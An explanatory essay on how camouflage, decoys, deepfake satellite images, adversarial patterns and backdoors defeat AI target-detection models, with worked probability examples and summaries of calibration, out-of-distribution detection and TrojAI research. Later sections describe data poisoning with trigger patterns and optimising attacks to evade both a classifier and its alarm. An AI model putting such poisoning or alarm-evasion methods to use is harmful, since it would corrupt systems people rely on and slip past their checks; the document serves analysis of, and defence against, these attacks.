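The most dependable way to check a single ship's broadcast position is still a satellite image. Scientific American describes how the company TankerTrackers.com finds a tanker in satellite images and compares its location with the one it broadcasts. This works only when a satellite has photographed the right stretch of sea at the right time. Global Fishing Watch could not test most of its suspect tracks because it had no images from the right moment.

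### Satellite images that no satellite took

On 30 July 2026, Google Earth introduced a feature that let users zoom in on a place, type what they wanted to see there and receive a satellite-style image of it. In *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), the nuclear-weapons analyst Matt Korda shows an image in which he used the feature to add a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. Within hours, other researchers had made images of bomb craters and burning buildings. The next day, Google temporarily withdrew the feature to work on stronger safeguards.

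Korda was openly demonstrating a risk, and no intelligence agency is known to have been deceived by his fake silo. He did not expect such images alone to influence targeting and worried more about panic and propaganda. For instance, a government that had bombed a school could publish a fake image of suspicious tunnels beneath it.

Google responded to the risk with a digital watermark called SynthID, which its software can check images for. Korda writes that researchers quickly disproved Google's assurance that users could rely on this check, though he gives no failure rate. Even a perfectly reliable watermark would identify only images from tools that add it. An opponent's own image generator would not add the watermark, so its absence is no evidence that an image is real.

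An agency is better protected against forgery when it downloads images from its own satellites, because a forger would then have to break into the system that stores them instead of posting a picture online. When files are passed on, digital signatures show whether anyone has altered them since the satellite operator signed them. Signatures don't protect against a forger who gets in before the operator signs the file, or against a dummy launcher that the satellite really photographed.

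The remaining check on images from elsewhere is to look at the same place again. This would soon expose Korda's silo as a forgery, since a silo takes months to build, stays where it is and should appear in other satellites' pictures. A forged image of a mobile launcher on a road is much harder to disprove, because a real launcher could have driven away before the next satellite image was taken.

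## Why past accuracy may not hold against an adapting target

Before an agency relies on a detection model, engineers usually measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures that they kept out of its training. These rates predict how the model will do on new pictures only if the new pictures resemble the test set. An opponent who uses camouflage and decoys is trying to make the new pictures differ from it.

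### Changes that ignore the model and changes chosen because of it

Pictures also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as when snow falls or an agency starts buying images from a different satellite. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, described both kinds of change when discussing underwater drones. The software company Latent AI quotes him on its website as saying that the sea floor in the Red Sea looks different from the sea floor off Hawaii, and that the AI must also adapt to "constantly changing adversary tactics".

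Snow can badly lower a model's hit rate, but it falls on launchers and farm lorries alike, and it doesn't change in response to the model. So testing the model on last winter's pictures gives engineers a reasonable idea of how it will do next winter.

An opponent picks the changes that hurt the model most. Suppose a launcher can appear in 20 ways, depending on its paint, its cover and the ground it stands on, and the model always detects it in 19 of them but never in the other one. If each appearance is equally likely, engineers will correctly measure a hit rate of 95 percent. But if the opponent discovers the exception and gives every launcher that appearance, the hit rate falls to zero without any change to the model.

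The two kinds of change may also differ in their timing. In *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, Noor and Payró (2026) analyse a game in which a predator approaches its prey under cover of forest noise. In a safe forest, each noise is independent of the one before. A predator adds noise as it gets closer, and Noor and Payró show that the sign of deception is a streak of noise that becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts. An analyst might look for similar streaks in a model's failures, but they would be a less reliable sign outside the game because real weather also produces streaks, with one cloudy day often following another.

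### A school that counts books

Computer scientists study the deliberate kind of change as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their homes, because it has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number of books then becomes a much weaker sign of how well a child will do.

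They turn this into a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier *f*, a rule that gives each case either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant can then change a case *x* into another case *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and receives

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Contestant gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so it changes a rejected case only if it can reach an accepted one for less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that its verdict on the changed case matches the truth about the original. We assume that changing a case never changes the truth about it, just as a launcher hidden under netting is still a launcher. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) makes the same assumption.

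A Jury that knows the costs can allow for them in advance. Suppose that children from homes with more than 100 books do well, and that any family will buy extra books to win a place, but only if it needs fewer than 50. The school should then require 150 books. Families that had more than 100 will buy any they still need, and the others won't, so the school admits only the children who are likely to do well. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs that includes this one, an efficient algorithm can come as close as desired to the best possible result. For costs in general, they proved that getting near the best result is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

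They also tried their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much each change would hurt a spammer, who cannot, for example, remove a link to malware without defeating the purpose of the message. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when the spammers changed little and the estimates were partly wrong.

Asking for more books works because the families of able children buy them too. An agency could lower its threshold until a launcher under cheap netting still caused an alert, but more lorries would then cause alerts as well, because farmers have no reason to make their lorries look less like launchers. The game also assumes that everyone wants the same verdict, while an army wants the model to miss its launchers and flag its decoys. War is closer to some older research on spam and computer intrusion, which Hardt and colleagues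 describe as zero-sum, with one side gaining exactly what the other loses. They thought a zero-sum model was a poor fit for admissions, where the school and a good pupil both benefit.

In the original game, Contestant knows the classifier. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) drops this assumption, because people will still try to improve their results even when the classifier is secret.

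The role of cost is the part of the theory that carries over best to detection. A launcher's owner can repaint it cheaply but can hardly change its length. A model that relies on length is therefore harder to fool than one that relies on colour, even if the two score equally well on the same test set. An analyst using an opaque model cannot tell which feature it relies on.

### One thousand sites

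A model's test results can differ greatly from its performance in the field. Suppose an agency watches 1,000 sites, 20 of which hold launchers, using a model that had a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 on its test set. If the sites resemble the test set, the model will flag 19 of the launchers and about 10 of the 980 empty sites, so about 66 percent of its alerts will be real.

The opponent then camouflages 10 of the launchers, which cuts the model's hit rate on them to 0.30, and puts decoys at 40 of the empty sites. The model flags each decoy with probability 0.90. The table gives the average results for camouflage alone, decoys alone, and both together.

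| | No deception | Camouflage only | Decoys only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers reported | 19 | 12.5 | 19 | 12.5 |
| Decoys reported | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Other false alarms | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Share of launchers found | 95% | 62.5% | 95% | 62.5% |
| Share of alerts that are real | 66% | 56% | 30% | 22% |

The camouflage causes all of the extra misses, and the decoys cause most of the drop in the share of alerts that are real. With both in use, the analyst gets about 58 alerts, of which 12 or 13 are real.

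If the agency repeats its test now, it will get 0.95 and 0.01 again, because the model has not changed and the test set still consists of pictures of bare launchers and of empty sites without decoys. Adding thousands more such pictures would make the two figures more precise but no closer to the rates at the 1,000 sites, which are now 0.625 and 0.046. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the US Defense Department lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be.

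The number of alerts has doubled, which might make someone suspicious, although it would also double if more launchers had arrived. A careful opponent could avoid the increase by using the same camouflage but only seven decoys. The model would then return about 29 alerts, as it did at first, but only 44 percent of them would be real.

### The most that an alert can prove

Decoys put a ceiling on the value of an alert, and the ceiling does not depend on how well the model did in its tests. The odds that a site holds a launcher change after an alert according to Bayes' rule:

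odds after = odds before × P(alert | launcher) / P(alert | no launcher)

Before the deception, the odds at any one site are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alert multiplies them by 95 (0.95/0.01), which raises them to almost 2 to 1, the 66 percent in the table.

Now let *h* be the hit rate, *f* the tested false-alarm rate, and *d* the share of empty sites that hold decoys the model cannot tell from real launchers. The model flags these decoys as often as it flags launchers, at the rate *h*, and flags the other empty sites at the rate *f*. The chance of an alert at a site without a launcher is then *dh* + (1 − *d*)*f*, and an alert multiplies the odds by

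*h* / (*dh* + (1 − *d*)*f*) ≤ *h* / *dh* = 1/*d*

The multiplier reaches 1/*d* only if *f* is zero, that is, if the model never raises a false alarm except at a decoy.

If the 40 decoys were perfect and the opponent used no camouflage, *d* would be 40/980 and 1/*d* would be 24.5. At best, an alert would raise the odds that an object is a launcher from 1:49 to 1:2, a probability of one-third, because the model could not distinguish the 20 launchers from the 40 decoys. With the tested false-alarm rate of 0.01, the probability would be 29 percent. Cutting that rate a hundredfold, to 0.0001, would raise the probability only to 33 percent. Without decoys, the same improvement would raise it from 66 percent to 99.5 percent.

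If the decoys receive the same range of scores as the launchers, the limit is the same for alerts above 0.99 as for alerts above 0.5.

The limit is higher if the model can partly tell decoys from launchers. A model that flags decoys a tenth as often as launchers has a limit of 10/*d*, or 245 in this example. Engineers can estimate how often the model flags decoys only if they have pictures of decoys, for instance from tests with their own. They cannot learn *d* from any test, because the opponent decides how many decoys to put out. An analyst can still calculate how much an alert could raise the odds for different values of *d*. If one empty site in a hundred holds a perfect decoy, an alert multiplies the odds by at most 100, and if one in ten does, by at most 10.

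### The Marines and the robot

In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, describes people deliberately defeating a detection system. He heard the story from Phil Root, who managed Squad X, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that gave infantry squads AI and autonomous machines. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which quotes the book, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to train it to detect people. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to touch the robot that carried the system without being detected.

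All eight Marines did it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole way. Another approached behind the branches of a fir tree.

Accounts of the story differ slightly. Scharre mentions one Marine under the box instead of two in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, and Business Insider reports that the Marines devised the game themselves. All rely on Root's recollection. DARPA (2019) confirms that Root managed Squad X and that the program had tested its systems with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, though that may have been a different occasion.

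The test is a weak measurement. Even if the eight attempts had been independent, a system that detects people 31 percent of the time would miss all eight about one time in twenty, and two people under the same box are not independent. These accounts also don't report how often the system detected Marines who walked up to the robot normally that day, so the tricks may not explain every miss. The Marines had posed for the training pictures and knew that the system had seen only people walking, an advantage few enemies would have. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and models have improved greatly since then.

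The story shows how little effort a successful change can take. The Marines found several methods within a day, without a computer or access to the software. Scharre points out that any human would have noticed the box moving.

### Whether AI favours the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects the hider to gain from AI. According to a reviewer of his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), his reason is that fakery is cheap and effective. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that the hider also gains because the two sides learn from different data. An army can photograph and measure its own launchers as often as it likes, while the other side has to train its models on noisy, incomplete and possibly false data about them. Lin (2025), reviewing *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, adds that the army can test its countermeasures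 on its own simulators.

Geist and Blumenthal argue that armies have not used deception all the time, despite its low cost, because planners improvised it and commanders hesitated to commit troops and equipment to a plan that would be worse than useless if the enemy saw through it. They think AI could make deception systematic through "fog of war machines", programs that would plan decoys, false radio traffic and the movements of real units together to confuse the other side. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND team that includes Geist, develop the idea in a report on AI and future warfare. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, such a program would also time troop movements for the gaps between satellite passes, and would sometimes reveal real forces if that added to the confusion.

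Geist also argues from the theory of computation that combining reports from many sensors into one picture of many moving targets is NP-hard, so more computing power does not guarantee an answer in time. Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case, which may never arise in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. The argument also has little to do with a model that scores one square of an image at a time, because that calculation is quick. For such a model, Geist's stronger point is that the hider knows what the real launchers look like and the engineers may not.

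Others think that hiding is becoming harder. Christian Brose, head of strategy at the defence company Anduril, wrote that "there will be nowhere to hide" in a world that is becoming one giant sensor (quoted in Corn, *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, 2026). Ryan and Singer concluded from the war in Ukraine that cheap precision weapons, guided by military and commercial sensors, have made deception harder. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* rates AI as better and much faster than people at finding objects in a cluttered background, but also as easy to fool. It advises armed forces to use AI for both finding and fooling.

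### The case for retraining

Pierson agrees that opponents adapt and concludes that agencies must update their models faster. She warns that a model trained on a fixed set of pictures can quickly go out of date as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. The risk is greatest in targeting, where a model may have to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90, not just a tank from a truck.

Pierson blames procedures more than technology. The government approves a model as if it were ordinary software, and the approval freezes it in the form the testers saw. Secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the new pictures they need for retraining. She wants the original approval to cover later retraining and updates, with continuous performance checks. She also wants training sets to include more unusual cases and more pictures without targets.

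Retraining can restore accuracy that a model loses when a target adapts. In a RAND simulation of vehicles fitted with radar reflectors, training on images of such vehicles restored nearly all of the accuracy that the reflectors had removed. But the researchers had placed the reflectors themselves, so they could label every image correctly.

An agency that has been deceived may label its new pictures wrongly. Suppose that in the example of the 1,000 sites, the analysts recognise all the ordinary false alarms but take every decoy for a launcher. They will pass on 48 or 49 pictures labelled "launcher", and 36 of them will show decoys. If the engineers also label every site without an alert as empty, about seven camouflaged launchers will go into the training set as examples of empty ground. Retraining on these pictures would teach the model to repeat these mistakes. *Mistake, Manipulation and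 Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a version of the game in which cases arrive one at a time and the designer revises the classifier along the way, but this too requires the designer to find out which verdicts were wrong. After the bombing of Kosovo, NATO could neither confirm nor rule out a third of the reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns.

### How fast each side adapts

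The best public figures on retraining come from Project AMMO, in which the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit update the models that underwater drones use to detect mines and other targets. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that update time fell by 97 percent, from six months to a few days, in an exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford, one of the officers in charge, said the new models had trained against "an expanded threat environment", according to Verdict. The project later received a $16.5 million deal, Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports, and is expanding beyond mines.

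Some soldiers no longer wait for a central office to update their models. Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said that units were building models in the field from drone and hand-held sensor data, according to Defense One (2025). That could shorten the delay between encountering a new disguise and training a model on it, though units in the field have less time to check their labels.

The Navy's figure covers only the update, not the time needed to notice that the opponent has changed something and to collect pictures of the change. Suppose an opponent changes its camouflage every 60 days, and the agency needs 30 days to notice and collect pictures. If retraining then takes six months, the model is always out of date. If it takes five days, the model is out of date for 35 days of every 60. Instant retraining would reduce that only to 30 days, so once retraining is down to five days, the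 agency would gain more by noticing changes sooner.

The evidence on how fast a hider can adapt is mostly anecdotal. The Marines took a day, and a soldier can paint stripes on a truck in an afternoon. But the Marines saw immediately that their tricks had worked, while the truck's owner may wait weeks to learn whether the stripes work, and may never be sure. None of these accounts covers both sides of the same contest, so they can't show whether Geist or Pierson is right about the balance between them.

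Retraining also helps more against some methods than others. Once engineers have pictures of a new camouflage, they can train the model to detect launchers under it if the camouflage leaves any trace of the launcher in the image. If a decoy produces the same image as a real launcher, retraining cannot help the model distinguish the two, and the limit of 1/*d* remains. To get past that limit, the agency needs different evidence, such as a radar image or a second photograph taken a week later.

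## Whether an opaque model fails without warning

Analysts will keep relying on a model that a new disguise has fooled unless they see some sign of trouble. If they see one, they can stop relying on the model and order other evidence. The sign might come from the alerts, the confidence score, a separate alarm for strange images, or the tests that engineers ran before the agency adopted the model.

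### Misses

A missed launcher produces no alert, so an agency would have to search for it. The model still scores the square that holds the launcher, and people could check the squares that score just below the threshold. But a good disguise pushes the score much lower. The printed roof patterns in Du and colleagues' street test would lower a car's score from 0.9 to about 0.3 or below.

The number of alerts is not much help either. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, camouflage alone reduced the average number of alerts from about 29 to 22. The number would fall by as much if seven launchers had driven away, and a few decoys would restore it. A random check of 50 of the roughly 978 unflagged sites would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the seven or eight missed launchers, and the person checking would still have to see through the camouflage.

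### How the score is computed

A typical classifier first computes a raw score *f* for each class it knows, and then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

confidence in class *k* = e^*f*ₖ / (e^*f*₁ + e^*f*₂ + … + e^*f*ₙ)

Suppose the classes are launcher, lorry and empty ground, with raw scores of 4, 2 and 0. The confidence in "launcher" is then 0.87. This confidence depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. A picture of something the model has never seen might get low raw scores for every class, say −6, −10 and −12, but the confidence in "launcher" would be 0.98, because launcher is the least bad match and the formula divides all the confidence among the three classes, leaving none for "none of these". Many detectors avoid this problem by scoring each class separately, but a strange picture can still get a high raw score.

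Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common class of networks can be almost certain about inputs far from anything in their training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of such units divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores change linearly with the input. If every value in an input is multiplied by a growing number, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the raw scores keep widening, and the confidence approaches 1. This happens for almost any starting input, however little it resembles the training data.

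The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on images. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs from those classes, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes, and 0.83 on blurred random noise.

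Engineers can change this behaviour. Hein and colleagues trained another version of the network to give low confidence on noise, and its average confidence on the house numbers fell to 0.26. On photographs much like the training set but from different classes, it stayed at 0.76. The 2023 paper *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* proves that adding an extra class to the network prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Neither remedy helps much with a misleading input that is close to the training data, which is what an enemy tries to produce by painting a real launcher.

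### Confidence on satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured how well confidence tracks accuracy in models for satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier on top of each to recognise types of scene. Then they added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

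Their main measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the model's answers into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 54 right. Its accuracy matches its confidence, so this group adds nothing to the calibration error. If the model gives another 40 answers at a confidence of 0.7 and gets 20 right, its accuracy is 0.2 below its confidence. This group makes up 0.4 of all the answers, so the total calibration error is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08.

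On clean images, the encoders averaged an accuracy of 0.84 and a calibration error below 0.04, so their confidence was close to their actual accuracy. Average accuracy fell to 0.34 under moderate cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest cloud, but confidence fell much less. The calibration error under the heaviest cloud ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and almost every model was overconfident. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs.

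The usual corrections did little. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean images. Under moderate cloud, the satellite-trained encoders still had an average error of 0.40 after this scaling. Averaging five separately trained classifiers helped only partly. A classifier built to represent its own uncertainty roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also tried setting aside the least confident tenth of the answers, as an agency might when it sends doubtful cases to a person. This improved the accuracy of the remaining answers on clean images, but the improvement shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened.

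The researchers used simulated clouds and did not retrain the encoders; retraining might change the result. A person who opened a cloudy picture would also see the cloud at once. But the confidence score failed as a warning even though nobody had designed the clouds to fool a model, so it would be optimistic to expect it to work better against netting designed to do so. Agencies that buy such models have little evidence for judging their confidence scores, since Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration figures in any of 152 papers that introduce models of this type.

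### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, so they can attach a written rationale and a statement of confidence to an alert. Their confidence can be even less informative. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about everyday photographs with an average confidence of 0.999 and got 55.6 percent right. All its answers scored above 0.9, so no threshold in the usual range would have separated right answers from wrong ones. Confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the words in very short answers, which may explain part of this result. The model is also small by current standards. The even smaller SmolVLM2-500M was overconfident too, but its scores varied more.

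Another approach is to have the model write down how confident it is. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers varied the image description and reasoning that a model had written before its confidence rating. Qwen3-VL-8B's rating of its visual reading hardly changed in 64 to 73 percent of cases, and in 70 to 79 percent after training meant to make its confidence more accurate. An analyst can learn little about the stated evidence from a rating that stays the same when that evidence changes. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which describes this training, traces most of the confident wrong answers in a hand-checked sample to visual details that the model had misread or made up.

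All these models were wrong without anyone attacking their confidence. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, found that an attacker can make a model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones without changing the answers. They also found that a separate model checking the first one fails once the attacker can reach it.

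### An alarm for unfamiliar images

Engineers can add a second program that judges whether an image resembles the training data. This program can warn of a miss because it can flag a square where the model found nothing, whereas a confidence score comes only with an alert.

The simplest version reuses the softmax scores. It takes the confidence of the top class,

*s*(*x*) = the largest confidence the model gives to any class for image *x*,

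and raises the alarm if *s*(*x*) is below a threshold *τ*. Engineers usually set *τ* so that 95 percent of familiar images pass, which means the alarm goes off wrongly on the other 5 percent. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives results for a model trained on a thousand classes of everyday photographs. At that setting, 59.9 percent of the unfamiliar images also passed, so the alarm caught about four in ten. A variant that combines the raw scores in a different way let 56.6 percent through. An alarm built on a vision-language model did better but still passed 42.8 percent, according to *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026).

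Such an alarm has the same trouble with rare events as the detection model. Suppose an agency processes a million squares a day and 1,000 of them contain something truly unfamiliar. The simple alarm would catch about 400 of these and go off wrongly on nearly 50,000 others, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The rates may also be worse on satellite images. *RS-OOD* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing alarms and the tests for them as poorly suited to such images, which are complex and highly varied and have little labelled data. The paper proposes an alarm that outperforms the earlier ones.

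### When somebody attacks the model or the alarm

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on images altered to fool a classifier. The attacks were not designed to evade the detectors. The researchers still judged all 16 inadequate, though two that share a method partly worked.

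That method compares the network's internal measurements of an image with those typical of each class, allowing for how the measurements vary together. The table compares one of these two alarms with the simple one, on a network trained on a thousand classes. It shows how often each alarm gave an ordinary image a higher familiarity score than an attacked one, which random guessing would do 50 percent of the time.

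| Attack on the classifier | Simple alarm | Alarm using internal measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Faint changes across the whole image | 4% | nearly 100% |
| Visible changes within one square patch | 22% | 90% |
| Smallest change that alters the answer | 61% | 49% |

The simple alarm did far worse than chance against the first two attacks because it takes high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar, and those attacks made the classifier very confident in a wrong answer. The attack in the second row is the closest to a patterned panel on a vehicle's roof, and the better alarm did well against it. But the attacker in the third row made smaller changes, which got past the better alarm even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

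An attacker who knows about the alarm can design against both programs at once. If *s* is the launcher score and *u* is the alarm's measure of unfamiliarity, the attacker's software looks for the pattern that gives the lowest value of

*s* + *λu*

where *λ* sets how much weight to put on evading the alarm. Hein and colleagues measured how much such an effort can achieve. They used a network trained on handwritten digits, with confidence as the alarm. On random noise, its confidence averaged 0.46 and the alarm caught practically every image. They then adjusted each noise image to raise the confidence. The results still looked nothing like digits, but the confidence was 1.00 on average and the alarm caught none of them. The version of the network that they had trained against this trick let only 4 percent of the adjusted noise through. It still passed 78 percent of the real digits that they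 had altered to make the network misread them.

These attackers edited pixels and had full access to the network. A printed pattern has to work in many views, and if the detector has an alarm, the pattern must also avoid triggering it in every view. That should make the attack harder, although none of these experiments shows by how much. An agency could also add alarms trained on known tricks, such as a model that searches for adversarial patterns.

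### Why a good decoy sets off nothing

Even a perfect alarm of this sort measures only how much an image differs from the training data. A zebra-striped truck differs from that data, but a good decoy does not, because its maker copied the launcher shown in the training images. If an image of the decoy is indistinguishable from one of a real launcher, the alarm goes off equally often for both, about 5 percent of the time at the usual setting, so it does not help the analyst tell them apart.

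Traditional camouflage benefits in the same way. A launcher under a false barn roof looks like a barn, and the training pictures contain plenty of barns. If the launcher is hidden in a tunnel, the image shows only an empty road, which is even more familiar. The alarm therefore works best against improvised or computed disguises that look odd, and worst against the careful imitation that armies have practised for a century. Opponents who learn that an agency uses such alarms have a reason to focus on imitation.

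### Backdoors

Suppose someone adds a few dozen pictures to a training set, each showing a launcher with an orange square on its roof and the label "lorry". The model learns to recognise launchers from thousands of correctly labelled pictures, but also learns that an orange square means a lorry. Engineers then test it on 100,000 new pictures. None shows a launcher with an orange square, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same as they would be for a model trained without the mislabelled pictures. Years later the opponent paints orange squares on its launchers, and the model reports them as lorries with high confidence, as it was trained to do.

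More testing would not find the rule unless somebody guessed the trigger. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and a trigger need not be a pattern at all. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car. The attacker mislabels the training images that contain the feature, without changing the pixels. The report also cites attacks that succeeded after poisoning as little as 0.005 percent of the training data, which would be 50 images in a million.

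An attacker does not have to get into a classified system to poison the model inside it. Many agencies and companies build on public data and on models trained by others, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to check all of this material. Some backdoors survive when engineers retrain a poisoned public model for their own task. Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, that victims may never see the original manipulation, only its effects on the output of a system that absorbed it long before.

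In principle, an opponent could plant a backdoor with paint. It might put the same white cross on fifty crude dummies and let the other side's analysts identify them. A model retrained on the analysts' correct labels might learn that a cross means a dummy. The opponent could then paint the cross on real launchers. Checking the labels would not reveal the backdoor, because every label would be correct.

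### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in models trained by others. Test teams prepared sets of models, some with backdoors and some without, and research teams competed to write programs that could tell them apart. The contests started with image classification and later included object detection and language models.

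Two methods emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's internal numbers. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when investigators can compare the model with similar ones known to be clean or poisoned. Trigger inversion works backwards from a particular answer, searching for an input pattern that reliably makes the model give it. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, particularly as the models grew.

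Trigger inversion also finds patterns that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and one trained mostly on images of launchers on concrete pads could likewise treat a pad as evidence of a launcher. Natural trojans caused false alarms throughout the programme. An opponent can also exploit one as if it were a planted backdoor, without having had access to the training data.

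The programs that searched for backdoors had trouble with some of those that had less reliable triggers. In one contest on language models, the four best programs separated clean from poisoned models perfectly when the triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. On a small set of models with weaker triggers, results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier contest, weaker triggers made little difference. An unreliable trigger can still be good enough for an army. Paint is cheap, so an army would gain a lot from painting orange squares on its launchers even if the squares hid only half of them.

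Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. An owner who finds a backdoor and repairs the model therefore cannot be certain that nothing remains.

Researchers have studied backdoors in models that analyze satellite imagery. He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, cites Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) on how vulnerable networks trained on satellite images are and how to defend them, and Vaidyanathan and Danet (2022) on detecting such backdoors. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2023) attacked models for remote-sensing data using a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse shapes and fine detail. Reese and colleagues describe a related technique in which the trigger is a slight change to the image's coarse components, almost invisible to people. An opponent would find such a change hard to paint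 on a roof, so the technique suits an attacker who can alter the image file after the satellite has taken the picture.

### Data as a military target

In *The Data Is the Target* (November 2026), Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco argued that militaries have a growing incentive to corrupt each other's data, because the United States, Russia, China and Israel increasingly use AI to analyse large amounts of data for military decisions. They conclude that data corruption could become a military strategy, and they expect serious consequences for civilian uses of data.

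The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* already recommends the strategy as a way to covertly degrade the AI of America's adversaries. It also warns that they may do the same to American surveillance and targeting systems, for example by contaminating terrain data. The institute's *Year Ahead 2026* gives a reason for restraint. Military and civilian organisations share and reuse data, so poison meant for one targeting system can spread to hospitals or aid agencies. It could presumably reach the attacker's own models the same way.

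These arguments are persuasive about motive and opportunity, but they do not show how often anyone has planted a backdoor. The lack of known cases is weak evidence either way, because a successful backdoor that its owner is saving for a war would leave no public trace. Decoys and netting are also cheaper, and they do not depend on a change made years earlier surviving every retraining since.

### What opacity adds

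A model that anyone can read may also fail without warning, so opacity may not explain all of these failures. Suppose a model uses a single published rule: report a launcher if the vehicle is longer than 11 metres, has eight wheels and stands beside an earth bank. It would report an inflatable dummy of the right length with eight painted wheels, placed beside a real bank. It would also miss a real launcher under netting that hides two of its wheels. An analyst who understands the rule perfectly would get no warning of either error.

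Engineers can add alarms to an opaque model. The alarm that compares internal measurements works on a network that nobody can read. So does STRIP, a method that Reese and colleagues describe for catching backdoors in use. It blends the incoming picture with several others and checks whether the model's answers change. Normally they vary with the blend, but a trigger tends to force the same answer every time. Some opaque models also become less confident on unfamiliar inputs without an added alarm. Hein and colleagues proved that the radial basis function network, an older design, spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes when an input is far from all its training examples. Such a network with thousands of reference points is hardly easier to understand than a ReLU network. Whether a model gives warning therefore depends largely on how its engineers built the confidence score and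 what they added to the model.

Backdoors are the exception, because opacity helps them cause failures without warning. Anyone who checked the rules of a readable model would notice the line "if there is an orange square, report a lorry". In an opaque model that rule is hidden among 40 million numbers, and the TrojAI teams had to build elaborate tools to search for such rules.

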